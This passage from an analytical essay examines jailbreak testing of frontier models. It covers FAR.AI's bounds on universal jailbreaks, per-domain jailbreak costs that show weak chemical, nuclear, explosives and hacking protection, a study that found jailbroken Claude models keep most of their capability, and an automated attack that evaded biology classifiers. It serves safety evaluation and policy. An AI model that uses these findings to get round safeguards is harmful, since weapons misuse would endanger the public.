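FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks produced no universal jailbreak for either model. If a share *p* of the attacks in FAR.AI's pool are universal, the chance that 1,000 random picks miss all of them is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%, and it is lower when *p* is higher. So, with 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of the attacks in the pool are universal.

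If *n* attack attempts in a row fail, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred failures give a bound of 3%, and 10,000 give 0.03%. More testing lowers the bound but never brings it to zero.

If 0.3% of the more than 100 million combinations in FAR.AI's pool were jailbreaks, there would be more than 300,000 of them. The true number could be zero, but the random test alone can't rule out many thousands.

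The bound also applies only to attacks drawn at random from that pool, so it doesn't cover the 500 attacks that an expert chose deliberately. Their failure is still good evidence, because hundreds of them worked on Grok 4.5, but it can't be converted into a percentage. The bound also doesn't cover adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can work particularly well against the best-protected models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The test is therefore least informative about the two models that did best on it.

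The 0.3% bound also depends on FAR.AI recognising any universal jailbreak it tried. If its screening and grading would have caught only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.6%. FAR.AI measured how often its evaluator missed successful attacks, but only on Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also checked 200 answers from older Claude and GPT models but, after a second review, found no successful attacks among them, so it could not calculate a miss rate for those companies' models.

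#### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI also converted its result of zero into a dollar amount. If 0.3% of attacks work, an attacker who picks at random needs to try about 333 on average to find one that does. Combining this with the cost of testing each attack, FAR.AI states with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least about $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

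That wording is too strong, because the calculation gives a minimum for the average cost, not for what any one attacker will pay. At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding a working jailbreak in the first 100 tries, for less than a third of that amount. The figure also assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools and searches its pool at random. An attacker with a better search method might pay much less, and one without the tools might pay more.

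Attackers can also save money by giving up early on weak candidate jailbreaks. For chemical weapons, this cut the estimated cost of a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 from $719 to $102. But FAR.AI's $14,200 minimum is the same whether or not attackers do this, so the real minimum for those who do may be lower.

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 result in biology, where random attacks also found nothing. FAR.AI's test could not distinguish the four models beyond that point, so the shared figure does not show that they protect equally well against biological misuse.

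One successful attack is much easier to interpret than a test that finds none. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, a list of known attacks that a well-protected model should resist, reflects this difference. A model that fails lacks state-of-the-art protection, but a model that passes may still be insecure. OpenAI was similarly cautious in its Astra document about a test of whether the model would cheat by attacking planted targets. Astra never did, and OpenAI wrote that the result "provides limited evidence about other tasks", a caveat that would also suit most claims about jailbreaks.

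### Why one average can hide a weak domain

If a company tests several domains but publishes one overall score, readers can't see how the domains differ. Timm and colleagues found such differences when they estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak separately for each domain.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | $102 | $307 |
| Biological weapons | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
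| Radiological and nuclear weapons | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Hacking | $206 | $581 |

FAR.AI calls protection weak if a jailbreak costs less than $500, moderate if it costs between $500 and $5,000, and strong above that. Grok 4.5's protection is strong in biology but weak in the other four domains, and a jailbreak for help with a chemical weapon costs $102. The average cost across the five domains is at least $2,960, which would count as moderate even though none of the domains is.

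FAR.AI doesn't average the costs this way. Its headline figure for Grok 4.5, $58, requires success in only one domain, so it doesn't show the strong result in biology. To check its method, FAR.AI used the median cost across the five domains, which is $164 for Grok 4.5 and doesn't show either the strong result or the weakest one.

An average percentage can also hide a weak domain. A model that blocks 99% of attacks in four domains and 54% in the fifth averages 90%, the same as a model that blocks 90% in all five. An attacker who doesn't care which weapon they use will choose the fifth domain, where the first model stops little more than half of attempts.

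If there is room for only one number, the result for the weakest domain is safer to publish than the average, which can hide a weak domain. But the weakest result can also mislead, since a hospital worried about hacking learns nothing about that risk from a poor score on explosives. A table with one row per domain avoids both problems and takes up only five lines.

### How a claim can outlive its evidence

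Companies rarely withdraw a robustness claim when the evidence behind it weakens. In 2025, Anthropic's case for its safeguards relied partly on the idea that a jailbroken model gives worse answers, so a jailbreak that greatly reduces a model's abilities probably won't help an attacker much. Anthropic cited the less detailed answers in its chemical exercise and an internal study of one jailbreak.

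Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. A model that has to decode a disguised question or follow elaborate instructions may have less capacity left to answer it. But a more capable model might do both, in which case the protection would weaken as models improved.

A year later, Zhu, Wang and two colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks from bug bounty participants, government red-teamers and published research to five Claude models. The models ranged from the small Haiku 4.5 to the much more capable Opus 4.6, which they also ran with its maximum amount of reasoning.

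The models answered multiple-choice questions from five sets covering scientific knowledge and reasoning, mostly in biology. The questions were harmless, so the models would also answer them without a jailbreak, which gave a baseline. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. They calculated how much of its normal accuracy each model had lost.

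When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on all five sets than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, so an attacker could lose more accuracy by choosing an older model than by jailbreaking the newest one.

The difference matters most for long projects, where errors add up. Suppose an attacker needs ten right answers in a row and can't check any of them, and the unprotected model gets each one right 90% of the time.

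| Invented case | Chance that one answer is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak tax | 90% | 35% |
| Tax of 7.7% | 83% | 16% |
| Tax of 33.1% | 60% | 0.6% |

The larger jailbreak tax leaves the attacker little chance of completing the project, while the smaller one leaves almost half of the original chance. Anthropic's threat model concerns long projects like this one, so a fall in the tax removes more protection than you would expect from the two percentages.

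Zhu and colleagues also tested 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed biology classifiers, and most failed to get past them. The main exception was an automated attack that takes resources to run. In a small test with 25 harmful biology prompts on three protected models, it evaded the classifiers on 92–100% of the prompts. It reduced the models' accuracy on harmless questions by less than 5%.

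None of this shows that Anthropic was wrong in 2025. The study didn't include Claude Opus 4, and Haiku 4.5's loss of about a third is close to the drop of about 30% in Anthropic's chemical exercise, although the two measured different things. The tax also hasn't disappeared everywhere. Models lost more on questions that need a lot of reasoning, and a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40% on average in an early test with an agent task. The study covered only Claude models and used harmless questions to represent dangerous ones.

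Zhu and colleagues concluded that safety arguments for the most capable models should not rely on the jailbreak tax unless someone has tested the particular model, jailbreak and task. In FAR.AI's report, Timm and colleagues didn't check whether jailbroken answers were correct, and they cite Zhu and colleagues' study as a reason not to expect wrong answers to protect anyone.

Readers of the 2025 claim had no easy way to know that one of its supports had weakened. If Anthropic had listed and dated the supports next to the claim, it could have crossed one out in May 2026 and explained what the rest still justified.

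### What rules and standards ask for

The legal rule closest to this problem is in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which forbids developers of the largest AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that one incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The listed causes include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law therefore treats chemical and biological weapons the same, regardless of how a company divides its classifiers. Explosives aren't on the list. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human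 oversight, so a misleading claim about stopping human hackers might not break this law.

The ban also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators added this exception while narrowing the bill, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final law sets it at $1 million per violation.

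Anthropic's 2025 announcement came before the law. I expect the exception would protect a company that published something similar now, since the footnote was accurate and the full report was public. Even so, a careful red team misunderstood the announcement. The law may deter companies from lying, but it does little to prevent accurate statements that most people will misread.

California also requires large developers to publish a summary with each new model, covering their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. It doesn't require them to name the attacks used, the standard of success, or the domains left out.

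The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further by asking companies to state the conditions under which their safety reasoning would no longer hold. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter assess the risks of CBRN weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each model, they send the EU's AI Office a report that lists these conditions and explains why they consider the model's risks acceptable. A company that relied on the jailbreak tax would have reason to list more capable models as one such condition. But the full report goes to the regulator, and the public gets a summary at most.

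STREAM, which GovAI lists among its September 2025 research papers, is a standard for reporting tests of models' dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Companies following it should explain what a test measured, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. The standard does not cover whether a model's safeguards hold, so a company could follow it completely and still publish a vague claim about jailbreaks. But most of its questions would work equally well for safeguards, so extending it should be fairly easy.

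The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guideline best matches the seven blanks, though it is voluntary. It recommends that developers publish how they tested their safeguards and what they found, explain how the safeguards apply across the different ways of accessing a model, and update the report with each major version. These recommendations cover the product and the date, which the other texts mostly omit.

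#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. They divide the main claim into smaller ones and connect each to its evidence, so that a reviewer can see what each claim depends on.

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report comes close to this form. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

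1. An attacker needs dozens of detailed answers over weeks or months.
2. To get them, the attacker needs a universal jailbreak.
3. Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and the ones people do find often weaken the answers.
4. If a good one spreads, Anthropic will probably notice and fix it.

Setting out the argument in steps lets readers see how new evidence affects it and check whether it holds for other hazards. The 2026 study weakens the second half of step 3, so the argument now depends more on jailbreaks being hard to find and on Anthropic fixing them quickly. If a chemical attack needs only two or three answers, step 1 fails for that hazard, and the remaining steps don't show that the safeguards protect against it.

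The company usually writes its own safety case, chooses which threats to include, and can present a weak argument neatly. A safety case is also long, and most people will see only the sentence in the announcement. That sentence therefore still needs to state its scope, but the company can use the safety case to check that it follows from the evidence.

### Does an exact claim help attackers?

The best argument against precise claims is that they show attackers which hazards a safeguard doesn't cover. Anyone who read Anthropic's footnote in 2025 learned that the new classifiers would not cover questions about chemical weapons. Announcing that a classifier is missing makes the gap easier to exploit. Security engineers often argue that a good system should stay secure even when attackers know how it works, but that principle, though sound, assumes a safeguard is in place.

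Announcing a gap helps more when more attackers would have found it anyway. Suppose a gap will stay open for 12 months if nobody mentions it, and 60% of capable attackers would discover it at once without help. Announcing it informs the other 40%. The announcement reduces total exposure if public pressure then gets the gap closed within 7.2 months (60% of 12), but does more harm than good if closing it takes longer.

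If a safeguard leaves out a whole domain, a large share of attackers would probably find out without help. They only have to ask questions in that domain and notice how few get blocked, as FAR.AI did with Claude Opus 4. A gap limited to one laboratory technique is much harder to find by chance, so publishing it would help attackers more.

This suggests publishing the broad categories and keeping the details private. A company could list each domain with its types of protection, for example "biological weapons: classifiers, refusals and monitoring" and "chemical weapons: refusals and monitoring". Anthropic already publishes a list of the areas where Fable 5's classifiers may intervene, so at least one company has judged this much safe to reveal.

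Evaluators can receive the rest in private, as when OpenAI gave its policy text to the UK AI Security Institute. California's law also lets a developer remove material from its published documents to protect public safety, but the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, which predates the law, opens with a similar note that the public version leaves out company secrets, information that could help attackers, and unfinished analyses.

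Private disclosure to an evaluator helps the public only if the evaluator can speak publicly. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement may know that a company's announcement is too broad but be unable to correct it. The agreement could let the evaluator state publicly, in one sentence, whether the announcement matches the evidence they saw. This would give attackers very little useful information.

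Customers and governments may skip precautions of their own if they believe a vague claim that a model has strong protection against all CBRN misuse. Some people might defend such a claim because attackers who believe it may never try a chemical question, but this deterrence lasts only until somebody tries one and posts the result.

Broad categories leave some doubt about borderline cases such as ricin. A company that doesn't want to publish its full list of toxins could still write "including toxins" or "excluding toxins", which would remove most of the doubt.
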